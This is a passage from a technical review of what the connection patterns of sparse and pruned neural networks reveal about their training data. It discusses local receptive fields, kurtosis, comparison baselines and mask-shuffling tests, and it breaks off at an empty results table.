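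Neurons with many connections also dominate the total. A neuron with 100 connections contributes 9,900 ordered pairs, while one with 20 contributes 380. When Pellegrini and Biroli grouped neurons by fan-in and repeated the count within each group, the masks were local in every group except those with the fewest connections.

In the whole-layer map, pixels feeding the same neuron lay close together, both within one colour and between colours. Horizontal and vertical displacements between them were slightly more common than others. Both effects grew as pruning went on. Pellegrini and Biroli also traced each second-layer neuron back to the pixels that reach it through the first layer, and these were also fairly close together.

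The preference for horizontal and vertical comes from the content of the photographs, not from the pixel grid, whose only axes are horizontal and vertical. When all the images were rotated by 20 degrees and the training and pruning were repeated, the preferred directions rotated with the images. Locality does not depend on the subject being in the middle of the photograph. The masks were still local when each image was shifted by a random amount each time it was shown to the network, with the edges wrapped around so that every pixel became equivalent on average.

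### Fewer images and meaningless labels

Local masks appeared only when the network was trained on a lot of data. As Pellegrini and Biroli reduced the training set to 2% of its size, pruning stopped improving accuracy and the masks came to resemble random ones. Even 5% of the training set is about 64,000 images, more than all of CIFAR-10. They suggest that with little data the random fluctuations in the weights become as large as the useful differences between them, so ranking weights by size cannot separate the two.

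The masks also depended on the labels. Pellegrini and Biroli merged the 1,000 classes into ten in different ways. One grouping put similar things together, such as dogs in one class and plants and food in another. A second grouping followed the classes' numbering in the dataset, which mixes unrelated things. The network reached more than 36% accuracy with the meaningful classes and at most 13% with the arbitrary ones, where guessing gives 10%. Although the images were the same, the masks were local only with the meaningful classes. Two partly meaningful groupings gave masks between these extremes.

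Whether a network develops local fields therefore depends on the task as well as the images. If it develops none, the images may still contain local structure that was not needed for the task, or that the network could not learn from too few examples.

### Kurtosis and edges

Photographs differ from random noise in many ways. The explanation that researchers have tested most closely concerns non-Gaussian statistics, and kurtosis is the usual way to measure these. For a quantity $x$ with mean $\mu$,

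$$\mathrm{kurt}(x) = \frac{\mathbb E\big[(x-\mu)^4\big]}{\big(\mathbb E\big[(x-\mu)^2\big]\big)^2}$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average. Every Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and excess kurtosis is the kurtosis minus 3. A quantity that takes two opposite values equally often has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible. A quantity that is nearly always close to zero but occasionally very large has a high kurtosis.

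An edge can lower or raise kurtosis, depending on what we measure. Sharp edges lower the kurtosis of pixel values. For example, a row of six pixels with a sharp edge in the middle, with values −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, has a kurtosis of 1. Blurring the edge so that the values become −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 1 raises the kurtosis to 1.73.

Suppose a neuron subtracts each pixel from the one to its right, and is applied at 20 places in an image with sharp edges. Its total is 0 at 18 places, 2 at the one place where dark turns to bright, and −2 at the one place where bright turns to dark. The average square of the total is 0.4 and the average fourth power is 1.6, so the kurtosis is 1.6/0.16 = 10. Sharp edges therefore give an edge detector's total a high kurtosis, even though they give the pixels a low one.

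### Artificial images with sharp or blurred edges

In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt built images in which they could set the sharpness of the edges. They began with a smooth random pattern $z$ that has Gaussian statistics, and turned each value into a pixel by

$$x = \frac{\psi(gz)}{Z(g)}$$

where $\psi$ is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, $g$ is the gain, and $Z(g)$ keeps the variance of the pixels at one. With a gain of 0.1, the values $z = 0.5$ and $z = 2$ give $\psi$ of 0.040 and 0.159, which keeps their proportions almost exactly. With a gain of 10, both give 1. A high gain therefore turns the smooth pattern into flat bright and dark regions with sharp edges between them.

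The images were 28 by 28 pixels and came in two classes, one with smaller blobs than the other. A dense network with 100 hidden neurons learned to tell the classes apart with over 98% accuracy. Because the network had no mask, its receptive fields are pictures of its weights. About half of the neurons detected the larger blobs, and these had large weights only in one small region. The weights of the other half formed waves across the whole image.

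Ingrosso and Goldt then trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same means and pairwise correlations in each class. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but no neuron developed a local field, and all the weights formed waves. The local fields must therefore come from relations among pixels that pairwise correlations leave out. In the original images, those relations come from the sharp edges.

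They quantified the difference with the inverse participation ratio, $\sum_i w_i^4 / (\sum_i w_i^2)^2$, which is 1 if a single weight is nonzero and 1/784 if all 784 weights are equal. The ratio measures how few weights matter, not where they are. Ten equal nonzero weights give 0.1 whether they are adjacent or scattered, so we also need the pictures to see that the large weights lie together.

Early in training, the network's error was the same on both kinds of image. The errors began to differ at about the time the weights became local. Networks seem to learn pairwise correlations first and finer regularities later.

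Ingrosso and Goldt also reduced the network to a single neuron whose learning they could write as an equation. One term depends on pairwise correlations, and another depends on the fourth-order cumulant, the part of the relation among four pixels that pairwise correlations do not explain. This cumulant is zero for Gaussian data. With the whole equation, the neuron's receptive field became more local as the gain rose, but without the cumulant term it was not local at any gain. The width of the local field grew with the distance over which pixels in the images were correlated, so field size here, unlike patch size in the BCPNN, gives information about the data.

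### Which non-Gaussian inputs produce local fields

Having non-Gaussian data is not sufficient. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out which kinds lead to local fields. They analysed a single neuron with a rectifier that learns to tell two classes apart, as in the blob task but with a row of inputs instead of a grid. They assumed that distant inputs are almost independent, that the statistics are the same at every position, and that an input pattern is as likely as its negative. If each input has a variance of one, the neuron's weights $\mathbf w$ change early in training according to

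$$\frac{2}{\tau}\,\frac{d\mathbf w}{dt} \approx \varphi(\boldsymbol\rho) - (\Sigma_0 + \Sigma_1)\,\mathbf w$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed. $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ hold the pairwise correlations of the two classes, and class 1 is the one with the longer-range correlations. The entry $\rho_i$ is the correlation in class 1 between input $i$ and the neuron's total. The function $\varphi$ gives the average product of an input's value and the sign of the total, so it measures how reliably they agree. The last term only limits the size of the weights. Whether a local field forms therefore depends on $\varphi$.

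For two extreme kinds of input, their formula for $\varphi$ gives these values:

| Correlation with the neuron's total | $\varphi$, Gaussian inputs | $\varphi$, inputs of −1 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.436 |
| 0.9 | 0.718 | 0.961 |

For Gaussian inputs, the push on a weight is always about 0.8 times the correlation between its input and the neuron's total, so no region gains an advantage. For inputs of −1 or 1, the inputs most correlated with the total receive a disproportionately large push. Their neighbours benefit too, since neighbours are correlated, and a bump forms while the other weights fall behind. When inputs have rare large values, the push on the most correlated ones is less than proportional, and the weights spread out in waves.

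Lufkin and colleagues conclude that local fields form when the excess kurtosis of single inputs is clearly negative, but not when it is clearly positive. They trained a single neuron on two families of artificial data with adjustable kurtosis, using 30 random starts for each setting. The inverse participation ratio was close to 1 for negative excess kurtosis and almost zero for positive. Networks of ten neurons behaved similarly, with local fields at an excess kurtosis of −0.93 and none at 3.28. When the second layer could also learn, some fields were not local even with negative excess kurtosis.

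They also proved that this neuron cannot learn a local field from a broad class of non-Gaussian data, the elliptical distributions, in which every contour of equal probability is an ellipse. One way to produce such data is to multiply each smooth Gaussian pattern by its own random contrast. Some patterns are then far stronger than others, so the data can be strongly non-Gaussian, but they contain no edges. In three simulations with elliptical data, including one in which the kurtosis of the neuron's total input was infinite, the weights formed waves or stayed nearly flat, as the proof predicts.

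The equation also predicts where a field will form. In 26 of 28 runs on one kind of data, it put the peak at the same input as the simulated training did. Only the starting weights differed between runs, so when the statistics are the same everywhere, a field's position reflects the random start, while its width and locality reflect the data.

This theory explains only some of the patterns that pruning reveals in photographs. Lufkin and colleagues did not observe fields with a preferred orientation, so the horizontal and vertical stripes that Pellegrini and Biroli found need a further explanation.

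### A Gaussian clone of the photographs

Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined the two lines of work in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*. They repeated the pruning experiment with a smaller network of two hidden layers, once on ImageNet32 and once on a Gaussian clone of it. The clone has the same number of images and is meant to match the means and pairwise correlations of the originals, but its images look blurred, with no sharp edges.

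After ten rounds, which left 2.8% of the weights, the masks from the real photographs were local, while those from the clone had no visible structure. Redman and colleagues calculated $S(\mathbf d)$ for each neuron and fitted a two-dimensional bell curve to it, taking the curve's width as the width of the field. The fields from the clone were significantly wider. The network, training and pruning rule were the same in both cases, so if the network or the pruning rule had produced the local masks, they would have appeared on the clone as well.

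However, the clone is not a perfect match, so it may differ from the photographs in more than its lack of higher-order structure. Redman and colleagues fitted a separate Gaussian to each colour of each class, using an average of only 100 images per class, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Separate fits cannot capture how the colours vary together, and 100 images can determine at most 99 independent directions of variation, while each colour has 1,024 pixels.

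Another concern is whether the network could learn to classify the clone. Pellegrini and Biroli found that local masks disappear when the classes are too hard to learn, and Redman and colleagues used the clone to look for local fields, not to assess accuracy. Ingrosso and Goldt's work with artificial images helps address this concern, because their network classified the Gaussian versions nearly as well as the originals and still formed no local fields.

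Together, the experiments support the conclusion that if a fully connected network trained in this way develops local receptive fields, its data very probably contain local structure that means and pairwise correlations do not capture.

### One-shot pruning, random pruning and the rise in kurtosis

Redman and colleagues also compared iterative pruning with two simpler methods. One-shot pruning trains the dense network once, then removes all the unwanted weights in one step. Its masks were noisier and less local than those from iterative pruning at the same sparsity, but far more local than random masks. *Neural Network Pruning Denoises the Features and Makes Local Connectivity Emerge* (2022), the published version of Pellegrini and Biroli's study, also found iterative magnitude pruning particularly effective at isolating meaningful connections.

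This limits how far the result extends to other sparse networks. Redman and colleagues think iterative pruning finds local fields partly because it starts from a trained dense network, and they question whether dynamic sparse training can do the same. Rewiring can produce patches in the BCPNN, but that model uses a different learning rule and was tested on simpler images. The pruning experiments are only indirect evidence about SET and RigL.

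After each round, Redman and colleagues measured the kurtosis, across the images, of each first-layer neuron's total, using the surviving weights after they were reset. The kurtosis increased almost steadily with iterative pruning, less with one-shot pruning and not significantly with random pruning. Iterative and one-shot pruning began to differ in kurtosis at a lower sparsity than in field width. Redman and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which pruning makes the totals less Gaussian, which makes the fields more local, which makes the totals even less Gaussian.

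They then tested single weights with a "cavity score", named after a method in statistical physics. For a neuron whose total has a kurtosis above 3, the score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{kurt}(\text{total without the weight}) - \mathrm{kurt}(\text{total})}{\mathrm{kurt}(\text{total})}$$

When the total's kurtosis is below 3, the sign of the score is reversed, so a positive score always means that removing the weight would make the total less Gaussian. For example, if a total has a kurtosis of 4.0, a weight whose removal raises it to 4.2 scores +0.05, and a weight whose removal lowers it to 3.9 scores −0.025.

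Before any pruning, the weights that pruning would later remove in the first two rounds had positive scores on average, and those it would remove from the fourth round on had negative scores. Redman and colleagues recalculated the scores after every round and found the same pattern each time. For example, the average score of the weights removed in round 8 was clearly negative until seven rounds had passed, when it turned positive. Pruning therefore removes weights at about the point when removing them starts to make the totals less Gaussian, although a weight's score had little connection with its size.

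An illustrative calculation shows why this might happen without kurtosis being the cause. Suppose a neuron adds an edge signal with variance 1 and excess kurtosis 7 to independent Gaussian noise from useless connections, also with variance 1. The excess kurtosis of the sum is $7/(1+1)^2 = 1.75$. If pruning halves the variance of the noise, it rises to $7/1.5^2 = 3.1$. Any method that removes noisy connections and keeps the edge signal will raise the kurtosis, so the increase may be a by-product of finding good connections. Redman and colleagues hypothesise that pruning maximises kurtosis, but acknowledge that proving this would require checking every possible choice of weights. Their scores are group averages and account for only one removal at a time.

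The elliptical data also show that high kurtosis in a neuron's total input does not make its receptive field local, and Lufkin and colleagues conclude that this kurtosis is the wrong quantity for explaining locality. Redman and colleagues see a conflict between the negative excess kurtosis that Lufkin and colleagues require and the positive values in their own network, and suggest that the way the networks were trained may explain it. But the requirement applies to single inputs, while the positive values are for neurons' total inputs, and sharp edges can lower the kurtosis of single inputs while raising that of the totals.

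Even the kurtosis of totals can rise or fall as fields become local. It fell below 3 in Ingrosso and Goldt's experiments, probably because their local neurons add up neighbouring pixels, which in blob images usually share one of two values, so the totals are nearly two-valued as well. In photographs, the most connected neurons subtract one stripe of pixels from another, so their totals are small in most images and large when an edge is present.

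### Why the masks are not a list of the data's features

Independent component analysis (ICA) searches directly for weighted sums of pixels whose values are as non-Gaussian as possible. On natural images it finds local patterns. If pruning recovered the same patterns, the masks could serve as a catalogue of the images' building blocks.

Redman and colleagues ran ICA on 50,000 ImageNet32 images and compared each mask with the most similar of 64 components. Most similarities were small, so pruning does not approximate ICA. They suggest this is because the network learned to classify images, whereas ICA learns to reconstruct them. They also note that the comparison is crude, since a rotation, for instance, might align some masks with components.

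The comparison may also understate the overlap because a mask has no signs, while a component has positive and negative weights. For example, the mask of the ten-pixel stroke detector has a similarity of exactly zero with the detector's own weights, because the five positive and five negative products cancel. Comparing the components with the surviving weights would have been a fairer test.

The experiment with merged classes gives a stronger reason not to treat masks as a full account of what the photographs contain, because the same photographs produced local masks with meaningful classes and featureless masks with arbitrary ones. ICA also responds to different properties of the data than the networks studied by Lufkin and colleagues. They applied it to inputs with an excess kurtosis of 7.66 and it found local fields, although positive excess kurtosis prevents local fields in their networks.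 A compact field is therefore good evidence of local structure in the data, but the set of fields depends on the method and the task.

### Connections that learn a span of time

In a time series, the equivalent of a patch is a stretch of consecutive measurements. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Sparse Network for Time Series Classification*, built a network that learns how long a stretch each filter should cover. Most networks for time series use filters of several preset lengths, because the length of the useful signal isn't known in advance. Xiao and colleagues instead gave every filter 39 positions and made most of them inactive.

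The span of a filter is the number of positions from its first active one to its last, inclusive. In a filter with five positions, the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a span of 5 and the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 has a span of 2. Training rewires the filters much as SET does, so spans can grow or shrink. Three stacked layers of these filters have a combined span of $s_1 + s_2 + s_3 - 2$ time steps, which is at most 115.

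Random growth rarely produces short spans. If 8 of the 39 positions are active at random, the average span is about 32. Xiao and colleagues found that the usual method of rewiring a layer as a whole rarely captured short stretches, so they divided the filters into three groups. The first group can use only the first 13 positions, the second the first 26 and the third all 39. If 3 of the first 13 positions are active at random, the average span is 8. These limits help the network cover many time scales, but some of the short spans in a trained network therefore come from the design.

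They tested the network on 85 single-variable time-series datasets, with series from 24 to 2,709 time steps long, and on three datasets with many variables. They report that it matched the accuracy of the best existing methods with less than half the computation of recent alternatives. This suggests that learned spans are useful, but high accuracy does not show that the spans match the time scales in the data. A direct test would use artificial series with a known time scale and check whether the spans follow it, as the field widths in Ingrosso and Goldt's work followed the correlation length.

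*AdaFSNet* (2024), a later network for time series, combines filters of various sizes, on the grounds that similar events can last for different lengths of time in different datasets and a wide range of sizes makes a match more likely. The network covers many time scales without having to identify the right one, so its connections reveal less about the time scale of the data.

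## The case that wiring mostly reflects the training rule, the architecture and simple input statistics

Sceptics argue that most of a network's learned wiring is usually predictable before training, even when a picture of it looks informative. In their view, connections gather wherever the inputs are active, the rule for dropping and adding connections shapes much of the rest, and the network's design limits which patterns can appear.

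### Pixels that never light up

The best-known picture in this literature is the MNIST map in which central pixels have many connections and border pixels have few. A map of each pixel's brightness variance over the training images should look similar, and computing it requires no network. The digits sit in the middle, so the variance is high there, and it is zero for any border pixel that is black in every image.

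There is a mathematical reason to expect the two maps to agree. RigL, the method of Evci and colleagues, adds the absent connections with the largest gradients. For neuron $i$ and pixel $j$, the average gradient over $m$ images is

$$G_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \delta_i^{(k)}\, x_j^{(k)}$$

where $\delta_i^{(k)}$ is the rate at which the error on image $k$ changes with the neuron's total. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) limits its size:

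$$|G_{ij}| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{m}\textstyle\sum_k \big(\delta_i^{(k)}\big)^2}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{m}\textstyle\sum_k \big(x_j^{(k)}\big)^2}$$

The first factor is the same for all the neuron's inputs, so pixels differ in their maximum score only through the second, which depends only on the pixel's brightness. If pixel A is fully lit in 25% of the images and black in the rest, its second factor is 0.5. If pixel B is fully lit in 0.25% of them and black in the rest, its second factor is 0.05. Pixel A therefore outscores pixel B whenever it exceeds a tenth of its own maximum. A pixel that is always black always scores zero, so RigL's score never favors connecting to it. The same inequality limits the updates to existing weights, so weights on rarely lit pixels also tend to grow slowly under SET.

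There seems to be no published comparison of a connection map with a variance map, so this objection rests on reasoning. It also applies to plots of selected pixels. Atashgahi and colleagues plotted the average brightness, for each digit, of the 50 MNIST pixels that QuickSelection had chosen, and the results resembled the digits. But the brightness comes from the images, so 50 pixels scattered by hand over the middle of the grid would probably produce similar dotted digits.

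Variance alone cannot explain the QuickSelection map, however. Atashgahi and colleagues rescaled the MNIST pixels before training, so all pixels that vary had the same variance, but the central ones still became the strongest, probably because of correlation. A central pixel helps the autoencoder reproduce many active neighbours, while a pixel that lights up in one image in 1,000 does little to help reproduce other pixels. Pairwise correlations are still simple statistics, so a sceptic could replace the variance map with a map of each pixel's average correlation with the others.

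Not every method of choosing pixels without a neural network works well. In the same experiments, a classifier using 50 MNIST pixels chosen by the Laplacian score, a ranking formula, was 20.7% accurate, compared with 93.5% for QuickSelection after 100 epochs. MCFS, which also uses no neural network, reached 88.7%. The experiments did not include ranking pixels by variance, the simplest alternative.

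Pixels that are always black can still end up connected. *Making a Spiking Net Work* (2022) describes a spiking network that learned from MNIST without labels. When each neuron also received a constant input, some neurons learned to respond to border pixels that never fired, and these pixels stood out in a map of the summed weights. Without the constant input, neurons connected only to pixels that had fired. The images were the same in both cases, so the learning set-up determined whether neurons connected to the empty border.

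The training algorithm may matter too. *Representations learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules* (2022) suggests that black border pixels might explain why a network's first hidden layer scored high on sparsity and selectivity when trained with plain gradient descent or a variant called Adadelta. The layer did not score high with two other variants, Adagrad and Adam, even though the images had the same black borders. The paper does not explain the difference.

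### Frequency bands in spoken digits

Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) used sound instead of images in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*. Their data were recordings of spoken digits that a model of the inner ear had converted into pulses on 700 channels, ordered by frequency. Their network had 110 recurrent neurons, which also receive the network's own earlier activity. Each neuron had several internal memory units that let it keep track of past input.

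In one version, every neuron received all 700 channels, and its weights stayed spread across them after training. Adorante and colleagues then added a penalty proportional to the size of the incoming weights, which pushed most weights to zero. The remaining weights were grouped in bands of neighbouring frequencies that differed from neuron to neuron. In the one run they plotted, 26 neurons lost all their input from the sound channels.

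The receptive fields formed bands, mostly at frequencies where the recordings contain many pulses. Counting the pulses in each channel would therefore have roughly predicted where the receptive fields formed. The experiment used a penalty that shrinks weights without moving any connections, so the result is only indirect evidence about rewiring.

The learned bands also missed an arrangement that helped the network. Adorante and colleagues hand-wired another version in which each neuron received one of ten windows of 74 neighbouring channels. It was about four percentage points more accurate on new recordings than the version with all channels. Adding the penalty to the all-channel version raised its accuracy by 2.5 points, but its fields stayed broad and overlapping and did not reproduce the hand-wired organisation. The remaining 1.2-point difference in accuracy was not statistically significant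 across ten runs of each network after correction for the paper's 39 comparisons (q = 0.092, threshold 0.05), although Adorante and colleagues describe the regularised network in their abstract as "substantially below" the hand-wired one. The difference in overfitting was clearer, as the gap between training and test accuracy was 4.5 points larger with the penalty than with hand wiring.

The windows helped because they followed the order of the frequencies. With the same number of connections per neuron, windows did 2.5 points better than random wiring. When Adorante and colleagues shuffled the channels first, windows did 0.5 points worse, a difference well within chance. So neighbouring frequencies belong together in these data, and the fields that formed under the penalty reflected this only coarsely.

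The advantage of the windows was not stable, though. In a second set of runs, which always trained for the full number of epochs, it was 1.0 points and not significant. With eight or ten memory units per neuron instead of five, it was almost zero. An expressive neuron may not need well-organised inputs, in which case training would do little to make its receptive field match the data.

### What a mask must cover and what it can leave to chance

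On MNIST, a network's connections need to do little more than cover the image. *Heterogeneous Connectivity in Sparse Networks* (Tomczak, 2025) tested this with fixed masks on a network whose first layer connects 784 pixels to 1,024 neurons at 90% sparsity. In one design, the fan-in fell steadily from 247 for the first neuron to 12 for the last, averaging about 78.

Tomczak first connected each neuron to a consecutive block of inputs starting at the first pixel, so a neuron with fan-in 12 received pixels 0 to 11. The largest fan-in was 247, which left 537 of the 784 pixels unconnected. The network received only the top eight rows of each digit image and most of the ninth. Its accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 97.5% for a network whose connections were spread evenly over the image. Choosing each neuron's inputs at random worked about as well as even spreading. The comparison used a single random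 seed, but the 22.5-point difference is far larger than the usual variation between runs, which was about 0.2 points in the dense network.

Both designs had the same fan-ins, so the loss came from which pixels they covered. Consecutive blocks need not be harmful in themselves, since blocks starting in different places could have covered the whole image.

Once the pixels were covered, the division of connections among neurons hardly mattered. At most sparsities, eight fan-in patterns and a random mask differed in accuracy by only about 0.2 points. In the most extreme design, about 900 of the 1,024 neurons had a single input each and a handful had all 784, yet accuracy was still 97.1%, compared with 97.8% for the dense network. Good accuracy on MNIST is therefore very weak evidence that the receptive fields match the digits.

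### The marks of growth rules and fan-in limits

When many masks suit the data equally well, the rewiring rule determines which one the network ends up with. Tomczak also trained networks with RigL and measured how unevenly it distributed connections by dividing the standard deviation of the fan-in by its mean. This ratio is zero when all neurons have the same number of inputs.

| Sparsity | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST (handwritten characters) | Forest Cover (54 map measurements) |
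|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.62 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.26 |
| 90% | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.53 | 2.10 |
| 95% | 3.48 | 3.61 | 3.64 | 3.17 |
| 98% | 5.49 | 5.71 | 5.69 | 5.13 |

Digits, clothing and handwritten characters gave nearly the same values at every sparsity, and so did different starting masks. The values for Forest Cover were lower, which Tomczak attributes to its small first layer. The presence of a few neurons with very many connections therefore reflects RigL and the network's shape, and tells us little about the images.

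This may happen because the gradients of all absent connections into neuron $i$ share the factor $\delta_i$. If $\delta_i$ is large, many of these connections score highly, and RigL adds many of them at once. SET grows connections at random, so it lacks this bias.

Some methods rule out uneven fan-in from the start. *SparseLUT* (Lou, Wu and Leong, 2025) trains networks for programmable chips on which a lookup table replaces each neuron's arithmetic. The number of table entries is proportional to $2^{\beta F}$ for $F$ inputs of $\beta$ bits each. With two-bit inputs, six connections take 4,096 entries and seven take 16,384, so most of the paper's MNIST networks have a fan-in of exactly six. The training method, a variant of DEEP R, activates absent connections at random when a neuron has too few, and gradually weakens the smallest until they disappear when it has too many. On MNIST, it produces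 equal receptive fields, whereas RigL produces very unequal ones.

With so few connections, the choice of inputs matters more than in Tomczak's experiments. Lou and colleagues report up to 2.13% higher accuracy on MNIST than with random wiring. A first layer of 256 neurons with six inputs each has only 1,536 connections, about two per pixel, so random wiring wastes some of them on pixels that are always black. Avoiding those pixels could account for part of the gain, and a variance map would be enough to identify them.

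The starting weight of a new connection also affects whether the connection survives. RigL starts new weights at zero, so the next drop is likely to remove a connection to a black pixel. QuickSelection draws starting weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. A connection to a black pixel can then start out stronger than many trained connections, and its weight would not change without a signal from the pixel. QuickSelection probably loses such connections because it adds random noise to every input, and training shrinks weights that only pass on noise. Without the added noise, the same growth rule might leave more connections at the border.

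### A grid of sensors that learned to look like an eye

The network's design can produce a clear pattern even when the inputs are spread evenly. Cheung, Weiss and Olshausen (2016), in *Emergence of foveal image sampling from learning to attend in visual scenes*, built a model with 144 sensors that start in a regular 12 by 12 grid. Each sensor takes a weighted average of the pixels around its centre, with weights that follow a bell curve. Training adjusts the position $\mu_i$ and width $\sigma_i$ of every sensor. The model samples an image four times and computes where to place the whole grid each time.

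Each 100 by 100 pixel image contained one MNIST digit at a random position, along with up to 20 fragments of other digits as distractions. The model had to name the digit, and its error counted at every look, which rewarded finding the digit quickly.

When the model could move the grid but not resize it, the sensors in the middle became small and closely packed, while those farther out became larger and more widely spaced. The primate retina has a similar layout, with sharp vision in the centre (the fovea) and blurred vision around it. Cheung and colleagues then let the model zoom as well, using a factor $s_z$ that multiplies both the distances between sensors and their widths. With zoom, the learned grid stayed much more uniform.

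| Sensor grid | Error, digits of one size | Error, digits of varying size |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed layout, can move | 11.8% | 31.9% |
| Learned layout, can move | 5.1% | 24.4% |
| Learned layout, can move and zoom | 4.0% | 24.1% |

The two learned grids were similarly accurate, but only the grid of the model that could move but not zoom had a dense centre. That model needed a few sharp sensors to identify the digit and many coarse ones to find it, while the model that could zoom shrank an even grid onto the digit. The digits were equally likely to appear anywhere, so the dense centre did not mean that the middle of the images was more important. Someone who saw only the final grid could easily have thought it was, especially after seeing MNIST connection maps.

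The data still had some influence. Varying the size of the digits increased the difference between the centre and the edge in the model that could only move, but did not significantly change the layout in the model that could zoom. The sensors also differ from the connections of a sparse network, because training slides them smoothly across the image and never adds or removes any.

### What the controls rule out

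Data may still affect wiring. On Madelon, QuickSelection ranked the 20 useful inputs above 480 planted noise inputs. Atashgahi and colleagues had rescaled these inputs too, giving all 500 the same variance. A variance map therefore could not have ranked them, though a map of average correlations might have.

Pruning produced no local masks on the Gaussian clone of the photographs. Unless the clone's known imperfections caused this result, the training rule, the architecture and simple input statistics cannot together explain the masks on real photographs.

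Hand-designed wiring gives further evidence that the data determine which connections are useful. On recordings of hand gestures, Adorante and colleagues gained 4.6 points over random wiring by connecting each neuron to one direction of motion, and almost nothing by connecting it to one patch of the image. On recordings of moving photographs, where the movement was the same for every class, patches helped and motion directions did not.

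The sceptical case is therefore stronger for some features of a mask than for others. On present evidence, simple statistics can explain most of the concentration of connections in the centre of MNIST images, and RigL's uneven fan-in comes from the rule and the network's shape. The local masks on photographs depend on something in the data beyond simple statistics.

### Baselines that separate the explanations

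A researcher who finds a pattern in a connection map can check whether it also appears in a few comparison maps, each made with a different possible cause removed.

| Baseline | What it leaves out | Likely source if the pattern is still there |
|---|---|---|
| Variance map | The network and its training | Simple input statistics |
| Untrained network | Learning | The architecture or the starting mask |
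| Shuffled labels | The link between inputs and classes | The inputs, the rule or the architecture |
| Another growth rule | The original rule | The data or the architecture |

The variance map should use the inputs as the network receives them, after any rescaling. If the network learns to reproduce its inputs, a correlation map should be included too. A useful test is whether the connection map still predicts accuracy among pixels of similar variance.

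The untrained network shows how much variation to expect by chance. In one of Tomczak's random masks, every pixel started with between 74 and 125 connections, so one pixel can have 1.7 times as many connections as another before any learning. For networks that start dense, the equivalent baseline is the network pruned before training.

Training on random labels separates the effect of the images from the effect of the task. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images with randomly assigned labels. They proved that, under certain conditions, the first layer's weights still line up with the principal components of the data. For two pixels that are usually bright together, these components are the pixels' sum and difference. Across many neurons, the weights then vary independently along the same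 two directions, whatever the random labels are. The proof uses symmetry. If the data and the starting weights look the same after a certain rotation or reflection, training cannot produce weights that favour one version over the other.

The proof assumes Gaussian inputs with mean zero and starting weights with no preferred direction. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the alignment also appeared in convolutional networks trained on either random or real labels. Maennel and colleagues explain the result for real labels by noting that a patch of a few pixels carries almost no information about an image's class. The alignment is hard to see in individual filters, so they pooled the filters of 70 networks to show it.

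Two details limit what this implies for connection maps. In a simulation with a fully connected network trained on random labels, the spread of the weights along each component first rose with the variance of the data and then fell, so the weights are not always largest where the data vary most. The proof does not carry over directly to sparse networks, because a mask treats each pixel separately and so breaks the symmetry between directions. Shuffling labels on a rewired network would therefore be a new experiment, and it would be uninformative for QuickSelection and other methods that never use labels.

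Comparing growth rules works best when sparsity and fan-in limits stay the same, because these also affect the wiring. On MNIST, connections concentrated on the central pixels under both QuickSelection's random growth and the guided growth of Sokar and colleagues. Neither growth rule is therefore likely to be the cause, but the comparison does not show whether the pattern comes from the shape of the digits or the blackness of the border. The complementary test is to change the data and keep the rule. RigL's uneven fan-in is nearly the same for digits and for clothes, so it fails as evidence about the images.

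## Do the exact connections matter, and does training find them again?

A sparse network can be accurate because it has the right connections, or because it has enough connections and almost any others would have worked as well. We can learn much from a picture of the mask only in the first case. Researchers test this in two ways. In the shuffling test, they keep the number of connections in each layer but place them at random, retrain, and see whether accuracy falls. In the repetition test, they train from another random start and compare the two masks.

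Shuffling destroys several kinds of structure at once. In the SET layer described earlier, with 784 pixels, 1,000 neurons and about 35,700 connections, shuffling would give every pixel about 45 connections, so a black border pixel would get about as many as a central one. It would also scatter each neuron's inputs across the image. If accuracy falls, more than the number of connections per layer mattered, but the test does not show which structure was responsible.

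### Shuffling masks chosen before training

*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) shuffled the masks of four methods that prune a network before training. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest random starting weights. SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient on a sample of training data and removes the weights with the smallest products. GraSP uses second derivatives of the error to keep the weights that help gradients flow. SynFlow scores each weight by the strength of the paths through it from input to output, and uses no data.

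Shuffling which connections were kept within each layer left the accuracy of all four methods unchanged or improved it. In one network, SynFlow had removed 69% of the neurons entirely. Shuffling reduced this to 3.5% and raised accuracy at the highest sparsities. With GraSP, keeping the weights it ranked worst gave the same accuracy as keeping those it ranked best.

The useful choice these methods make is the share of weights to keep in each layer. Choosing these shares well is enough to beat random pruning that removes the same fraction from every layer. In VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, such random pruning preserved full accuracy only up to 20% sparsity, compared with 59% for SNIP and SynFlow and 93.1% for magnitude pruning after training. Magnitude pruning before training gets its layer shares from the scale of the starting weights, which by convention differs between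 layers. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same scale, it did no better than random pruning.

*Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (Singh and Liu, 2021) looks for an explanation in the weights that remain after pruning. Shuffling barely changed the distribution of their values within each layer, so the network starts training with a similar mix of weights.

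Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, found the same for SNIP, GraSP and lottery tickets pruned in one shot. They then made "random tickets" without any pruning method, using a simple formula to set the share of weights that each layer keeps and choosing the positions within each layer at random. In a ResNet with $L$ layers, the share in layer $l$ is proportional to $(L-l+1)^2 + (L-l+1)$, so a 32-layer network keeps about 3.5 times as large a share in layer 1 as in layer 16. The table gives test accuracy in per cent at 95% sparsity.

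| Network and data | Lottery ticket | SNIP | GraSP | Random ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
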